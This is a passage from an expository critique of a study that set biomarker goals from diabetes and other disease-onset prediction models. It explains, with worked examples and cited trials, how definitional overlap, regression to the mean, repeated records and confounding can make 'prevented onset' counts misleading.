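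The definition of chronic kidney disease makes the problem worse. A participant had it if eGFR was below 60 at two consecutive checkups, or if it was below 60 once and a line fitted through all the person's readings crossed 60 before the last one. Suppose a participant's eGFR drops to 58, then returns to 66 and stays there. The recovery prevents two low readings in a row and helps keep the fitted line above 60, so the participant probably won't count as having the disease. The same recovery can put the later points on the non-onset side of the diagram. The rise in eGFR would then look like a possible reason the person stayed healthy, although it is part of how the person was classified as healthy.

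Using the same data, the researchers also built models to recognise each disease from measurements taken at the same checkup. The AUC of these models was at least 0.992 for ten of the diseases, and 1.000 for diabetes, hypertension and obesity. These results show how closely the inputs and the disease definitions are related, since one would expect such values if the diagnosis could be read directly from the inputs.

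Checklists for prediction studies warn about this kind of overlap. *PROBAST+AI* includes a question on whether researchers assessed the outcome without using predictor data. The original version, reproduced in *Artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and prognosis of ocular trauma* for a review of research on eye injuries, was more direct: "Were predictors excluded from the outcome definition?" Both versions are about prediction models, but the overlap is arguably not a fault in the onset models, since it is reasonable to predict next year's HbA1c from this year's. It is a bigger problem in the retrospective comparison, where the readings that show improvement can come from the same checkup as the diagnosis.

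### Does it help that most pairs leave out the definition?

A defender of the comparison could reply that most diagrams don't include a measurement that defines the disease. Diabetes is defined by two inputs, HbA1c and blood sugar. Each input appears in 24 of the 300 pairs, so 47 pairs include at least one of these two, and the remaining 253 (84%) have other measurements on both axes. If people who stayed healthy had improved only in HbA1c and blood sugar, the difference between the groups would be small.

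This is a good reply if all 300 diagrams count equally, but the researchers dropped those without a boundary. A predicted-onset record has no boundary for a pair of inputs if no plotted change in them can bring the risk below the threshold. This is more likely for two weak inputs than for a pair that includes HbA1c. In the extreme case, all 253 pairs without HbA1c or blood sugar would drop out, and every remaining diagram would include a reading from the definition. If 60 of the 253 had a boundary, 47 of the 107 remaining diagrams (44%) would include such a reading, compared with 16% before any were dropped.

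This seems to matter, because Nakamura and colleagues report that HbA1c and blood sugar had dominant effects on the diabetes boundaries in their diagrams, and that eGFR contributed strongly to the boundaries of most kidney records. But it is hard to say how much the dropping changed the comparison. The researchers found no boundary in 91.5% of diabetes diagrams across all the test records, and they don't give a separate figure for the predicted-onset records. Some pairs of ordinary inputs did have boundaries, such as the triglycerides and waist of the participant whose diagrams they followed from year to year.

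The reply also depends on the assumption that only one or two of the 25 inputs reflect the definition. The hypertension model included systolic, diastolic and mean arterial pressure, and the researchers also mention blood pressure readings from the limbs. If six of the 25 inputs were blood pressure readings, 129 of the 300 pairs (43%) would include at least one, before any diagrams were dropped.

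Measurements that aren't in the definition can also change along with those that are. Someone whose BMI rises from 24 to 26 will usually have a larger waist too, so a diagram with waist on one axis would partly reflect the change in BMI that made the person obese.

The overlap is probably smallest for locomotive syndrome. Participants had this condition if they scored 16 or more on a mobility questionnaire, and the researchers had removed questionnaire answers from the inputs. Even at the same checkup, the AUC for recognising it was only 0.811. A significant difference for locomotive syndrome would therefore be better evidence than one for diabetes or obesity, although it could still come from a marker or a confounder.

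### Disease that changes the measurements

The improvement and the diagnosis also occurred within the same three years, so the comparison doesn't show which came first. The disease could have affected the measurements instead of the other way round, which is called reverse causation.

Suppose a participant's kidneys begin to fail soon after the first checkup. The damage raises their blood pressure in the second year, and their eGFR is low enough for a diagnosis in the third. In a diagram with blood pressure on one axis, this participant's later points might all be on the onset side. The record would then support the idea that failing to lower blood pressure led to the kidney disease, although the kidney disease raised the blood pressure. Another participant, whose kidneys stayed healthy, might have a lower reading at the second checkup by chance and count as improved.

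The same thing can happen with measurements that don't affect the disease. If kidney disease raises urate, people who develop it will tend to have high urate at later checkups, and people who don't will more often fall below a urate threshold.

Some of the errors would work against the hypothesis. A participant who is diagnosed with diabetes at the first later checkup may start taking a drug and have normal blood sugar at the third. That participant is a true positive with an improved diagram, which makes the difference between the groups smaller. People who attend more checkups also have more chances to cross a boundary and to be diagnosed. So the shared period doesn't always exaggerate the benefit, but it makes the result hard to interpret in either direction.

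Measuring improvement in one period and counting only later diagnoses would avoid much of this confusion. Researchers have used this design to study people who return to normal blood sugar. Even with separate periods, some false positives would have stayed healthy whatever they did, and some of their high readings would have fallen because of regression to the mean.

### Repeated records from the same people

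The researchers compared records, and one person could contribute several. Somebody with a checkup every year who develops diabetes in the fourth year could contribute three true positives, from the first, second and third years. The measurements in these records would be similar, and the checkups that followed each one would overlap, so together they provide much less information than records from three different people.

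The published counts suggest that some participants contributed more than one of the records that were followed by diabetes. Over the whole study, 142 of the 3,238 participants newly developed diabetes, so a random fifth of the participants would include about 28 of them. However, 50 of the diabetes test records were followed by the disease within three years. The 24 that the model correctly flagged therefore probably came from fewer than 24 people.

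A Wilcoxon rank-sum test normally treats every record as independent, so repeated records from the same person make its p-values too small. Suppose a test on 12 true positives and 19 false positives, all from different people, gives a p-value of 0.10. If each person contributes an identical second record, there are 24 and 38 records, as in the diabetes comparison, and the p-value falls to about 0.02. The result is now "significant", although the second records add no information. The real records were not exact copies, so the effect would be weaker, but a test that grouped records by person would have been safer.

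One person can be in both groups. For the participant whose triglycerides and waist the researchers followed, the model first predicted onset four years before the diabetes developed. The comparison covers only the next three years, so this record would be a false positive and count as an example of prevention. If the model also predicted onset at the checkup one year before the diabetes, that record would be a true positive and count as an example of the disease.

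### Eleven tests

Testing 11 diseases gives 11 chances to find a difference by luck. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%. But the chance of seven or more such p-values would be less than one in a million, so multiple testing alone can't explain the overall pattern.

Multiple testing matters more for a patient interested in one disease. A common correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers the limit for significance to about 0.0045 here. Nakamura and colleagues used the usual limit of 0.05, so a result that only just passed might not be significant after the correction, especially if repeated records had already made its p-value too small.

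Moons and colleagues distinguish imprecision, which comes from a small sample, from bias, which is a systematic error. The dementia comparison is mainly imprecise because it has only five records, and more participants could fix that. More participants would not fix the problem with how diabetes is defined, because the same blood tests would still measure both improvement and disease.

### Checking the whole later record

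A point from a later checkup can fall on the non-onset side of a diagram even if the model would still predict onset. The diagram was made for the first checkup, and the 23 inputs that aren't on its axes may later differ from the values the algorithm assumed.

In the worked diagram, for example, a blood sugar of 110 was enough only with a waist of 94 cm. If the patient reaches 110 but has a waist of 98 cm, the diagram still counts as improved, even though the model would calculate a 21% risk from the patient's actual record and predict onset.

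Conversely, small improvements in ten measurements might together bring a person's risk below the threshold, even if no later point crosses a boundary in any single diagram. This person's share would be 0%, even though the model no longer predicts onset.

The researchers could have checked for both by putting each complete later record into the onset model. They had already used these records to test whether step 2 produced realistic measurements. They did not report whether the model would now predict non-onset for the people who improved in most of their diagrams.

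This check would show whether people who reach a goal on a two-variable diagram usually leave the onset group, according to the model used to set the goal. It would not show that improving prevents disease, because people whose later records have a low predicted risk would often stay healthy for the same reasons that the model predicts well, including the overlap with the definition.

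## Why most predicted cases that stayed healthy cannot be counted as prevented

Suppose a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 people a 20% risk of diabetes within three years. About 20 of them will develop it in that time and about 80 will not. If the threshold is 20%, the model predicts onset for all 100, so the 80 or so who stay healthy are false positives. Nakamura and colleagues would label these people's records "prevented onset", even if nobody had done anything to prevent the disease.

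The 20% is a risk under current habits and medical care, so a few of the 80 may have avoided diabetes by taking up exercise or starting a drug. But the model already predicts that about 80 people will stay healthy, so that number is not evidence of prevention.

### How many false positives to expect

The 11 Iwaki models predicted onset for 1,438 test records, of which 967 (67%) were false positives. False positives made up most of the predicted cases for every disease, from 58% for hypertension to 85% for locomotive syndrome.

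Many false positives are to be expected with thresholds this low. The highest was 25.6%, for hypertension. A person just over the 7.0% threshold for chronic kidney disease has a 93% chance of staying free of it. Of the 103 people predicted to develop the disease, 84 (82%) were false positives. This share is lower than 93% because many of the 103 had predicted risks well above the threshold.

The number of "prevented" cases also depends on where the researchers set the threshold. At 13.2%, the model produced 38 false positives in the diabetes test data. At zero, it would predict onset for everyone, and all 1,559 records without later diabetes would count as prevented cases, although nobody's health would be any different.

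Real prevention, on the other hand, might not show up in these counts. Suppose half of the participants who were heading for diabetes avoided it by losing weight. Nakamura and colleagues split the participants at random, so this would have happened as much in the training group as in the test group. The model would have been fitted to the lower risk, and the number of false positives would again match its predictions. Detecting prevention from a shortage of cases requires knowing the risk without the weight loss, which the model does not estimate.

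### Why high readings fall without treatment

The retrospective comparison relies on both the number of false positives and the finding that their measurements improved more often than those of the true positives. But some improvement is bound to happen when researchers select people for a high reading.

A person's blood sugar varies from one test to the next. *Impact of analytical and biological variations on classification of diabetes* (Chai, Ma and colleagues, 2017) gives the natural variation in fasting blood sugar within a person as 5.7% and the laboratory's error as 2.5%, which combine to 6.2%. At a level of 95 mg/dL, this is a standard deviation of about 6 mg/dL.

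Suppose people's usual levels are normally distributed with a mean of 95 and a standard deviation of 8, and that readings vary around each person's usual level with a standard deviation of 6. The variance of the readings is 8² + 6² = 100, and 64% of it comes from real differences between people. For somebody with a reading of 115, the expected usual level is therefore

95 + 0.64 × (115 − 95) = 107.8.

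Far more people have a usual level near 108 than near 122, so a reading of 115 is more likely to come from someone at 108 on a high day than from someone at 122 on a low day. Because of this effect, called regression to the mean, the next reading will be about seven points lower on average, even without treatment.

*Regression to the mean* (2005) explains that the effect is more noticeable when measurements have more error and when researchers follow up only people selected by a baseline value. The retrospective comparison similarly follows only people with a high predicted risk. Several of their 25 inputs may have been unusually bad on the day of the first checkup.

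Regression to the mean can be very large. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* (Linden, 2013) examined the medical costs of chronically ill health plan members over two years in which the plan ran no programme for them. Average costs for the most expensive fifth of patients fell from $20,000–$27,000, depending on the disease, to $7,000–$10,000. Costs for the cheapest fifth rose from under $300 to $4,700–$8,000. A programme for the expensive patients would have appeared highly successful over those two years even if it had done nothing.

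### One good reading out of three

A diagram counts as improved if just one later checkup falls on the non-onset side, so crossing a boundary by chance is much easier.

In the worked example, the usual levels of people with a reading of 115 have a standard deviation of 4.8 around 107.8. About two thirds of these people are therefore between 103 and 112.6. If the boundary is at 110 and nobody's usual level changes, their chances of crossing it are:

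| Usual level | At one later visit | At any of three later visits | By the average of three visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **103** | 88% | 99.8% | 98% |
| **107.8** | 64% | 95% | 74% |
| **112.6** | 33% | 70% | 23% |

A person whose usual level is 112.6 is above the boundary on most days, but still has a 70% chance of counting as improved.

Regression to the mean can explain a difference between true and false positives when the risk of falling ill depends on a person's usual level. Without that dependence, it would affect both groups equally. Suppose 2,000 people have a first blood sugar reading of 115, and that the usual level is 103 for half of them and 112.6 for the other half. Doctors don't diagnose the disease from blood sugar, so its definition can't create a link between the readings and the diagnosis. The disease develops in 10% of the people at 103 and 40% of the people at 112.6,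 whatever their later readings are.

| | Fall ill | Stay healthy |
|---|---|---|
| **At least one later reading below 110** | 381 | 1,320 |
| **No later reading below 110** | 119 | 180 |

The boundary looks like an excellent goal even though crossing it had no effect on anyone. Nobody received treatment, and nobody's usual level changed. Still, 88% of the people who stayed healthy crossed it, compared with 76% of those who fell ill, and the risk was 22% for people who crossed and 40% for people who did not. People who stayed healthy were more likely to have had a misleadingly high first reading. Their usual level averaged 8.2 points below that reading of 115, compared with 4.3 points below for the people who became ill.

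Better measurement wouldn't remove the problem. Chai and colleagues found in simulations that averaging repeated tests makes classification more consistent. If people in the example had to get the average of three readings below 110, far fewer of those at 112.6 would cross by luck. But crossing would then be a better sign of a low usual level, so the misleading contrast in risk would grow to 16% for people who crossed and 39% for the rest.

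### What happens when people simply repeat the test

A British diabetes prevention trial shows how often this happens. Before the trial's programme began, researchers tested people twice, a median of 40 days apart. In *Discordance in glycemic categories and regression to normality at baseline* (Sampson, Elwell-Sutton and colleagues, 2018), 950 people had a first fasting blood sugar of 6.1 to 6.9 mmol/L, or about 110 to 125 mg/dL. At the second test, 36% of them were below 6.1 mmol/L, almost exactly the patient's boundary of 110 mg/dL, and another 12% were in the diabetic range.

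In the invented example, about 61% of people with a reading of 115 would fall below 110 at the next test, so the example overstates how quickly readings fall back in a group like this. The researchers had invited many of these people because of obesity or an earlier high reading, and their usual levels may have been higher than those in the example. But the 36% comes from a single repeat test, and the share would be larger with three chances to cross.

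Sampson and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 36% may have changed their diet after hearing the first result. Chai and colleagues simulated the effect of random variation alone by treating the readings of 3,326 adults in Singapore as true levels and adding random variation to them. In the simulations, people with a true level between 6.1 and 6.9 had a normal result on 27% of single tests.

Chance is a weaker explanation for a later normal result when somebody starts far from the boundary. Sampson and colleagues also repeated the HbA1c test, counting results below 42 mmol/mol (6.0%) as normal. The second result was normal for 40.5% of people who were exactly at 42 the first time, but for only 1.1% of those at 47. If a person at 47 later has a normal result, it probably reflects a real change.

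Researchers disagree about how much regression to the mean explains. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* treats it as a statistical consequence of any imperfect correlation between two measurements, and warns against inventing causes for it. A reply, *Scientific Misunderstanding*, objects that it only describes a pattern and doesn't explain why any one person's value changed. The objection is fair, because a high reading does have causes, such as an infection or a snack before the test. But when the infection passes, blood sugar falls while the long-term risk of diabetes stays the same. A person's improvement counts as prevention only if its cause also reduced the risk of disease.

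### Returning to normal in routine checkups

Over several years, a large share of people return to the healthy side of a clinical boundary without taking part in any prevention programme. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Associations between non-traditional lipid parameters and normoglycemic reversion*, used records from a Chinese company's health checkups between 2010 and 2016 to follow 14,735 adults with prediabetes, defined as a fasting blood sugar of 5.6 to 6.9 mmol/L. After an average of 2.9 years, 6,406 were below 5.6 mmol/L (about 101 mg/dL).

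The paper gives this share as 56.53%, but 6,406 out of 14,735 is 43.5%. Its table shows that the other 8,329 people, or 56.5%, still had high blood sugar. The lower figure also fits similar research. *Evaluation of the role of atherogenic index of plasma* followed 15,421 people with prediabetes for a median of 2.9 years, after which 42% had normal fasting blood sugar, 42% still had prediabetes and 16% had developed diabetes.

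Liu, Jian and colleagues (2025) found in *Association between remnant cholesterol levels and reversion to normoglycemia from prediabetes* that 49% of people with prediabetes who were not obese (3,973 of 8,109) returned to normal blood sugar. They used the same company's database as Huang and colleagues, so the two results are not independent.

Other populations have lower rates. *Achieving prediabetes reversal in China*, a national study of middle-aged and older Chinese adults, found that 21.5% returned to normal over four years. In *Epidemiological features and prevalence patterns of prediabetes outcomes*, 25% of the Malaysian patients did so over two years. *Brief lifestyle interventions for prediabetes in primary care* reports that 19% of the placebo group in the American Diabetes Prevention Program returned to normal.

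This variation probably comes partly from how far people started from the boundary. In *The heterogeneity of reversion to normoglycemia according to prediabetes type*, 17.4% of all patients had returned to normal after three years, compared with 40.7% of those whose only abnormal result was a fasting blood sugar below 110 mg/dL. In Huang and colleagues' study, those who returned to normal had also started closer to the boundary, at an average of 5.84 mmol/L, compared with 6.04 for the others.

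Huang and colleagues' study had no intervention, although they write that their result "highlights the potential effectiveness of targeted intervention strategies". Some participants may have improved their diet or lost weight after a checkup, but the records don't show how many. Returning to normal blood sugar is associated with a lower risk of later diabetes (51% lower in *Regression from prediabetes to normoglycaemia and the role of cardiometabolic risk factors*), but people who were never far above the boundary would also have a lower risk.

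Randomised trials can separate the returns to normal that a programme causes from those that would happen anyway. Wang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of Different Intervention Modes in Lifestyle Intervention*, combined ten trials and found that people in lifestyle programmes were 1.44 times as likely to return to normal as people with usual care. So if 100 people return to normal with usual care, 144 do in a programme group of the same size. If the programme doesn't stop anyone from returning to normal, 100 of those 144 (69%) would have done so without it.

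### How many healthy people owe their health to crossing

Of the people who crossed their boundary and stayed healthy, some may have stayed healthy because they crossed. The others would have been fine anyway. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give a formula for the possible size of the first group. They call the quantity the probability of necessity, or PN. Here it is the probability that a person would have fallen ill without crossing, given that they did cross and did stay healthy:

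PN = P(ill if not crossing | crossed and stayed healthy).

Suppose a model predicts that 100 people will develop a disease, and the following happens to them. The 67 who stay healthy match the overall share of false positives in the Iwaki data, but the other figures are invented.

| | Stay healthy | Fall ill |
|---|---|---|
| **Cross the boundary** | 50 | 13 |
| **Do not cross** | 17 | 20 |

Suppose we also know that 60 of the 100 would stay healthy if nobody crossed, so 40 would fall ill. The 37 people who did not cross would have the same outcomes as before, so 20 of the 40 would be among them. The other 20 must be among the 63 who crossed.

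PN is highest if all 20 people who would have fallen ill without crossing are among the 50 who crossed and stayed healthy. It is then 20/50, or 40%, but this requires that the 13 people who crossed and fell ill did so because they crossed. If those 13 would have fallen ill anyway, they are part of the 20, and only seven of the 20 are among the 50 healthy people. PN is therefore at least 7/50, or 14%.

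Tian and Pearl's general formulas give the same numbers:

Lower bound = [P(healthy) − P(healthy if nobody crosses)] / P(crosses and healthy) = (0.67 − 0.60) / 0.50 = 14%

Upper bound = [P(ill if nobody crosses) − P(does not cross and ill)] / P(crosses and healthy) = (0.40 − 0.20) / 0.50 = 40%

A negative lower bound counts as 0%, and an upper bound above 100% counts as 100%. If crossing never makes anyone ill, PN equals the lower bound. In that case, crossing prevented seven cases, although all 67 healthy people would be recorded as "prevented onset". Of the other 60, 17 never crossed the boundary and 43 crossed it but would have been healthy anyway.

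The calculation depends on the 60%, and health records can't supply this number by themselves. It includes what would have happened to the 63 people who crossed if they hadn't, which nobody observed. Tian and Pearl show that without such causal information, records place no limit on PN at all. The same table of 100 people is compatible with any of these:

| Would stay healthy if nobody crossed | Lowest possible PN | Highest possible PN |
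|---|---|---|
| **17%** | 100% | 100% |
| **46%** | 42% | 68% |
| **60%** | 14% | 40% |
| **67%** | 0% | 26% |
| **80%** | 0% | 0% |

Of the 37 people who did not cross, 17 stayed healthy, which gives the 46%. Applying this figure to the people who crossed assumes that they would have done equally well without crossing, which is right only if there is no confounding. In the blood sugar example, the assumption was wrong because people who crossed tended to have a lower usual level to begin with. If the true figure is 60%, the assumption gives a range of 42% to 68%, entirely above the correct range of 14% to 40%.

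At 67%, crossing the threshold makes no difference to the total number of cases, but PN could still be as high as 26%, because crossing might prevent the disease in some people and cause it in the same number of others. This seems unlikely for most biomarkers, but the deaths in the ACCORD blood sugar trial show that aiming for a lower value can do harm.

*From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) describes the two sets of data researchers need to use the bounds. Both cover people comparable to the person in question, but the treatment was random, or as good as random, in the first set and arose naturally in the second. The Iwaki project supplies only the second.

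With both kinds of data, researchers can often narrow the range by calculating it separately for groups of similar people. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) gives an example from Kuroki and Cai's breast cancer study of 192 patients. They estimated a related quantity, the share of all patients whose outcome depended on the factor under study. The range was 0% to 23.7% for all patients together, and averaging the results for separate groups narrowed it to 0% to 16.8%, which still includes zero.

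### What false positives can still teach

False positives are useful for checking a model. Of the 62 diabetes test records for which the model predicted onset, 24 (39%) were true positives. If the average predicted risk for these 62 records was also about 39%, the model was accurate for them as a group. An average of 60% would mean that it overestimated their risk.

They can also help researchers decide whom to study. *Clinical and metabolomic predictors of regression to normoglycemia* compared 111 people whose blood sugar returned to normal with 380 whose did not. *A predictive study of glycaemic reversal in Chinese individuals with prediabetes* used machine learning for a similar purpose, with 942 people who returned to normal and 850 who did not. In both studies, the people who returned to normal had lower blood sugar at the start. Regression to the mean would produce this difference too,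 so researchers looking for what helps people recover have to account for starting blood sugar.

Such comparisons can suggest a treatment to test. Liu and colleagues found that 56% of people in the lowest quarter for remnant cholesterol (cholesterol that is neither LDL nor HDL) returned to normal blood sugar, compared with 42% in the highest quarter. They suggest that lowering remnant cholesterol may play an important role in recovery, but a trial would need to test this because their study didn't lower anyone's cholesterol.

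Some false positives are more informative than others. For example, two people might each have a first reading of 115 and never develop diabetes, but one has later readings of 104, 107 and 103, while the other has 116, 114 and 117. The retrospective comparison would count the first person as a success for the boundary, but that person may just have had an unusually high reading on the first day. A second test at the start would help rule this out. If two first readings averaged 115, the expected usual level in the worked example would be 110.6 instead of 107.8. Researchers looking for something that protects people might learn more from the second person, whose blood sugar stayed high for years without leading to diabetes, even though that person never crossed the boundary.

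## What studies of people who returned to normal blood sugar can show

Nakamura and colleagues measured improvement and disease over the same three years. To separate the two, researchers can use a landmark study, in which they choose a date, classify people by what has happened up to then, exclude anyone who already has the disease, and count only later cases. Several research groups have used this design to find out whether people with prediabetes stay healthier after their blood sugar returns to normal.

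### What a landmark date fixes

A landmark removes the false benefit in the earlier example, where blood sugar is 105, 115 or 130 at random at each of three checkups. Suppose researchers use the first checkup as the landmark, leave out people with a reading of 130, who already have diabetes, and compare people at 105 with people at 115. In both groups, five out of nine people have a 130 at one or both of the next two checkups, so the researchers correctly find no benefit from a reading of 105.

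The order of events is also clearer. Treatment started after a diagnosis can no longer affect who counts as improved, and people who attend more checkups no longer get more chances to cross a boundary. Undiagnosed early disease can still bias the results, because it may raise someone's readings at the landmark.

The design does not make the people who cross the boundary similar to those who don't. In the earlier example, 2,000 people had a first reading of 115, and dropping below 110 had no effect on anyone. With the next test as the landmark, people with a lower usual level would still drop below 110 more often. Later, 18% of those who did would fall ill, compared with 35% of those who didn't, so crossing the boundary would seem to cut the risk almost in half.

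### Later diabetes in eight cohorts

*Regression from prediabetes to normoglycaemia and the role of cardiometabolic risk factors* arrives at a similar figure with real data. The researchers combined eight long-running studies from the United States, Australia, Japan and Iran. These included 8,191 people with a fasting blood sugar in the prediabetic range, 5.6 to 6.9 mmol/L (100 to 125 mg/dL), and at least two follow-up visits. The landmark was the first follow-up, a median of 2.9 years after the start:

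| Status at first follow-up | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal blood sugar** | 2,425 | 29.6% |
| **Still prediabetes** | 4,436 | 54.2% |
| **Diabetes** | 1,330 | 16.2% |

The researchers then looked for diabetes at later visits. People who had returned to normal blood sugar developed diabetes at a 51% lower rate than people who still had prediabetes (hazard ratio 0.49, 95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.57). The hazard ratio was 0.26 when a diagnosis from fasting blood sugar required two high readings, and 0.61 when the researchers allowed for people who died before they could develop diabetes.

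The researchers treated the 1,330 people who already had diabetes at the landmark as "left-truncated", a statistical term for cases that occur before the period under study. Counting their diabetes as an outcome in the group that did not return to normal would have made 23% of that group cases from the start, compared with none of the people with normal readings. With these cases left out, the 51% describes the other 6,861 people, who had avoided diabetes for about three years. A patient choosing a goal today doesn't yet know whether they will avoid it that long.

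Here too, people who started close to normal were much more likely to return to normal. When the early cases are left out, 51% of those in the lowest quarter of starting blood sugar had done so at the first follow-up, compared with 19% in the highest quarter. Starting blood sugar also predicted later diabetes, with a 16% higher risk for each additional 0.1 mmol/L. But the researchers do not list it among the factors they adjusted for in the main analysis. Those were mostly measurements from the first follow-up, such as blood pressure, body size and blood fats.

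They did repeat the comparison separately for people whose starting blood sugar was in the lower and upper halves of the group, and the reduction in risk was almost the same (53% and 52%). So large differences in starting blood sugar probably don't explain the result. Smaller differences remain within each half, though, and one reading is an imperfect measure of a person's usual level. In the example with 2,000 people, everyone had the same first reading, so adjusting for it would not have removed any of the false benefit.

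In the study, people who returned to normal blood sugar and lost weight had an 82% lower risk of diabetes than people who still had prediabetes and gained weight. The researchers measured weight change between the first and second follow-ups, but they were already counting new cases of diabetes at the second follow-up, so the figure can't show that the weight change came first. Some people may have lost weight because of a diagnosis, or because untreated diabetes can cause weight loss, which would make weight loss look less protective than it is. Most of the 82% reduction also has little to do with losing weight, since people who returned to normal with a stable weight had a 74% lower risk than the same comparison group.

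The outcome, diabetes, is also still defined by blood sugar, and the fasting threshold is 7.0 mmol/L. At the first follow-up, the median fasting level was 5.3 among people who had returned to normal and 6.05 among those who hadn't. If everyone's level then rose by 0.1 a year, people at 5.3 would take 17 years to reach 7.0 and people at 6.05 would take nine and a half. A lasting drop in blood sugar therefore delays the diagnosis almost by definition, whether or not it protects the heart, kidneys or eyes.

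### Heart disease decades later

Cardiovascular disease does not have this overlap, because doctors don't diagnose it from blood sugar. In *Prediabetes remission and cardiovascular morbidity and mortality*, Vazquez Arreola, Gong and colleagues (2025) studied it using long-term follow-up from two diabetes prevention trials. They classified participants by whether they were in remission, 2,402 in the US Diabetes Prevention Program after one year and 540 in a trial in the Chinese city of Da Qing after six years. In the US trial, remission meant a fasting blood sugar below 100 mg/dL, a reading below 140 two hours after a sugary drink, and an HbA1c below 5.7%.

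Of the US participants, 275 (11.5%) were in remission. Over the next two decades, their rate of cardiovascular death or hospitalisation for heart failure was 1.74 per 1,000 people per year, 58% lower than the 4.17 among the others.

| Outcome in the US trial | Cases, remission | Cases, no remission | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cardiovascular death or heart-failure hospitalisation** | 8 | 147 | 0.47 (0.23–0.97) |
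| **Heart-failure hospitalisation** | 1 | 71 | 0.12 (0.02–0.90) |
| **Cardiovascular death** | 7 | 93 | 0.70 (0.32–1.53) |
| **Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death** | 19 | 209 | 0.81 (0.50–1.31) |
| **Death from any cause** | 28 | 331 | 0.78 (0.53–1.16) |

The main result depends on very few events. At the other participants' rates, the remission group would have had about 19 events instead of eight, and nine hospitalisations for heart failure instead of one. The differences in the last three rows are smaller and could be due to chance. The 58% figure is also unadjusted. In their abstract, the researchers describe the corresponding hazard ratio of 0.41 as "fully adjusted", but their detailed results list 0.41 as the crude value and 0.47 as the adjusted one.

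In Da Qing, 72 of the 540 participants were in remission. Fifteen of them died of cardiovascular disease or went to hospital with heart failure, compared with 160 of the other 468. The adjusted hazard ratio was 0.45 (0.26 to 0.78).

Vazquez Arreola and colleagues argue that remission, a return to normal blood sugar, should become a treatment goal alongside weight loss. When they wrote, the major diabetes associations recommended prevention programmes but set no blood sugar target for people with prediabetes. The researchers compare this goal to lowering high blood pressure and cholesterol to prevent heart disease, which doctors already do. They also cite an earlier trial, PLIS, in which people who reached remission had lost about as much weight as people who didn't. Those in remission responded better to insulin and had lost more of the fat around their organs, so a weight goal alone would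 not have reflected this difference in health.

A better response to insulin might protect the heart, with normal blood sugar only a marker of that response. This explanation fits the PLIS result equally well.

The researchers also looked for a simpler goal that needs only a fasting test. They tried several cut-offs in the US data, and 97 mg/dL was the lowest with a statistically significant reduction in both of the cardiovascular outcomes they checked. Significance depends on the size of the effect and on how many people fall on each side of the cut-off, so a larger study could easily produce a different number. They want controlled studies to confirm the value before doctors use it as a target.

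In another analysis, the researchers dropped the landmark and compared the 875 US participants who reached remission at least once during the whole follow-up with those who never did. They found a hazard ratio of 0.43. This comparison favors the remission group, because someone who first reaches remission in year 12 must have survived until then, while someone who dies in year three has had few chances to reach it. The researchers adjusted for diabetes and for the time people had lived with it, but this does not remove the advantage.

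### The same trials by assigned treatment

Both trials assigned people to groups at random, so researchers can also compare the original groups, regardless of the blood sugar people reached. Goldberg, Orchard and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Long-term Metformin and Lifestyle Interventions on Cardiovascular Events*, compared all 3,234 US participants this way after a median of 21 years. By then, 98 people in the placebo group, 101 in the metformin group and 111 in the lifestyle group had had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes. The hazard ratio for the lifestyle programme compared with placebo was 1.14 (0.87 to 1.50), which makes a reduction of more than 13% unlikely. Yet the programme was still preventing diabetes, which 53% of the lifestyle group had developed, compared with 60% of the placebo group.

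Goldberg and colleagues suggest several reasons. After the first three years, the trial offered everyone a group version of the lifestyle programme. Many participants took drugs that protect the heart, and statin use was more common in the placebo group than in the lifestyle group (62% against 56%). Most cases of diabetes were mild, because frequent testing had caught them early.

The Da Qing trial had a better result. It randomly assigned 33 clinics, not individual patients, to provide usual care or six years of help with diet, exercise or both. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reported the 30-year results in *Morbidity and mortality after lifestyle intervention for people with impaired glucose tolerance*. Cardiovascular events had occurred in 48% of people in the lifestyle groups and 59% of those with usual care, a hazard ratio of 0.74 (0.59 to 0.92). Life expectancy was 1.44 years longer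 in the lifestyle groups.

This is the best evidence in either trial that preventing diabetes also prevents heart disease, but only 135 of the people followed up had received usual care. The trial database PEDro rates Gong and colleagues' report 6 out of 10. The criteria it did not meet include concealed allocation, which keeps recruiters from knowing who will get which treatment, and similar groups at the start. Goldberg and colleagues note that the Da Qing participants were at higher risk than the Americans, because smoking and high blood pressure were more common among them and their diabetes was worse, so they may have had more to gain.

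For cardiovascular death, the two ways of comparing people can be set side by side:

| Hazard ratio for cardiovascular death | By assigned treatment (lifestyle or control) | By result (remission or none) |
|---|---|---|
| **US trial** | 1.40 (0.85–2.29) | 0.70 (0.32–1.53) |
| **Da Qing** | 0.67 (0.48–0.94) | 0.51 (0.28–0.91) |

In both trials, the comparison by blood sugar result looks more favourable. The intervals are wide, especially in the US trial, so chance could explain some of the difference.

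When Gong and colleagues adjusted for when people developed diabetes, the effect of the Da Qing programme was no longer statistically significant. They take this as a sign that much of the benefit came from delaying diabetes. That would support the idea behind a blood sugar goal, but the study did not randomise when people developed diabetes. The programme's own goals were more vegetables, less sugar and alcohol, more exercise and, for overweight people, weight loss.

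### Why achieving a target differs from being assigned to a programme

Random assignment makes whole groups comparable, but it doesn't make the people who reach normal blood sugar comparable to the others in their group. Suppose a trial has 1,000 people in a lifestyle programme and 1,000 in a control group. In each group, half the people are robust, with a 5% risk of heart disease, and half are frail, with a 15% risk. The programme has no effect on heart disease, but it brings blood sugar back to normal in 36% of the robust people and 4% of the frail ones.

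| | People | Heart disease | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Programme, normal blood sugar** | 200 | 12 | 6% |
| **Programme, high blood sugar** | 800 | 88 | 11% |
| **Programme, everyone** | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| **Control, everyone** | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

People who returned to normal blood sugar have a 45% lower risk of disease than the rest of their group, even though the programme prevented no cases. Of the 200 who returned to normal, 180 were already robust when the programme began.

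The ACCORD trial showed this with a real target. Assigning people to a low HbA1c target increased deaths, yet the people who got close to that target died less often. Look AHEAD, a trial of a lifestyle programme for people with type 2 diabetes, had similar results. Goldberg and colleagues cite it as showing that the programme did not reduce cardiovascular events, while Vazquez Arreola and colleagues cite a later analysis in which participants who had been in remission at least once had substantially fewer of these events.

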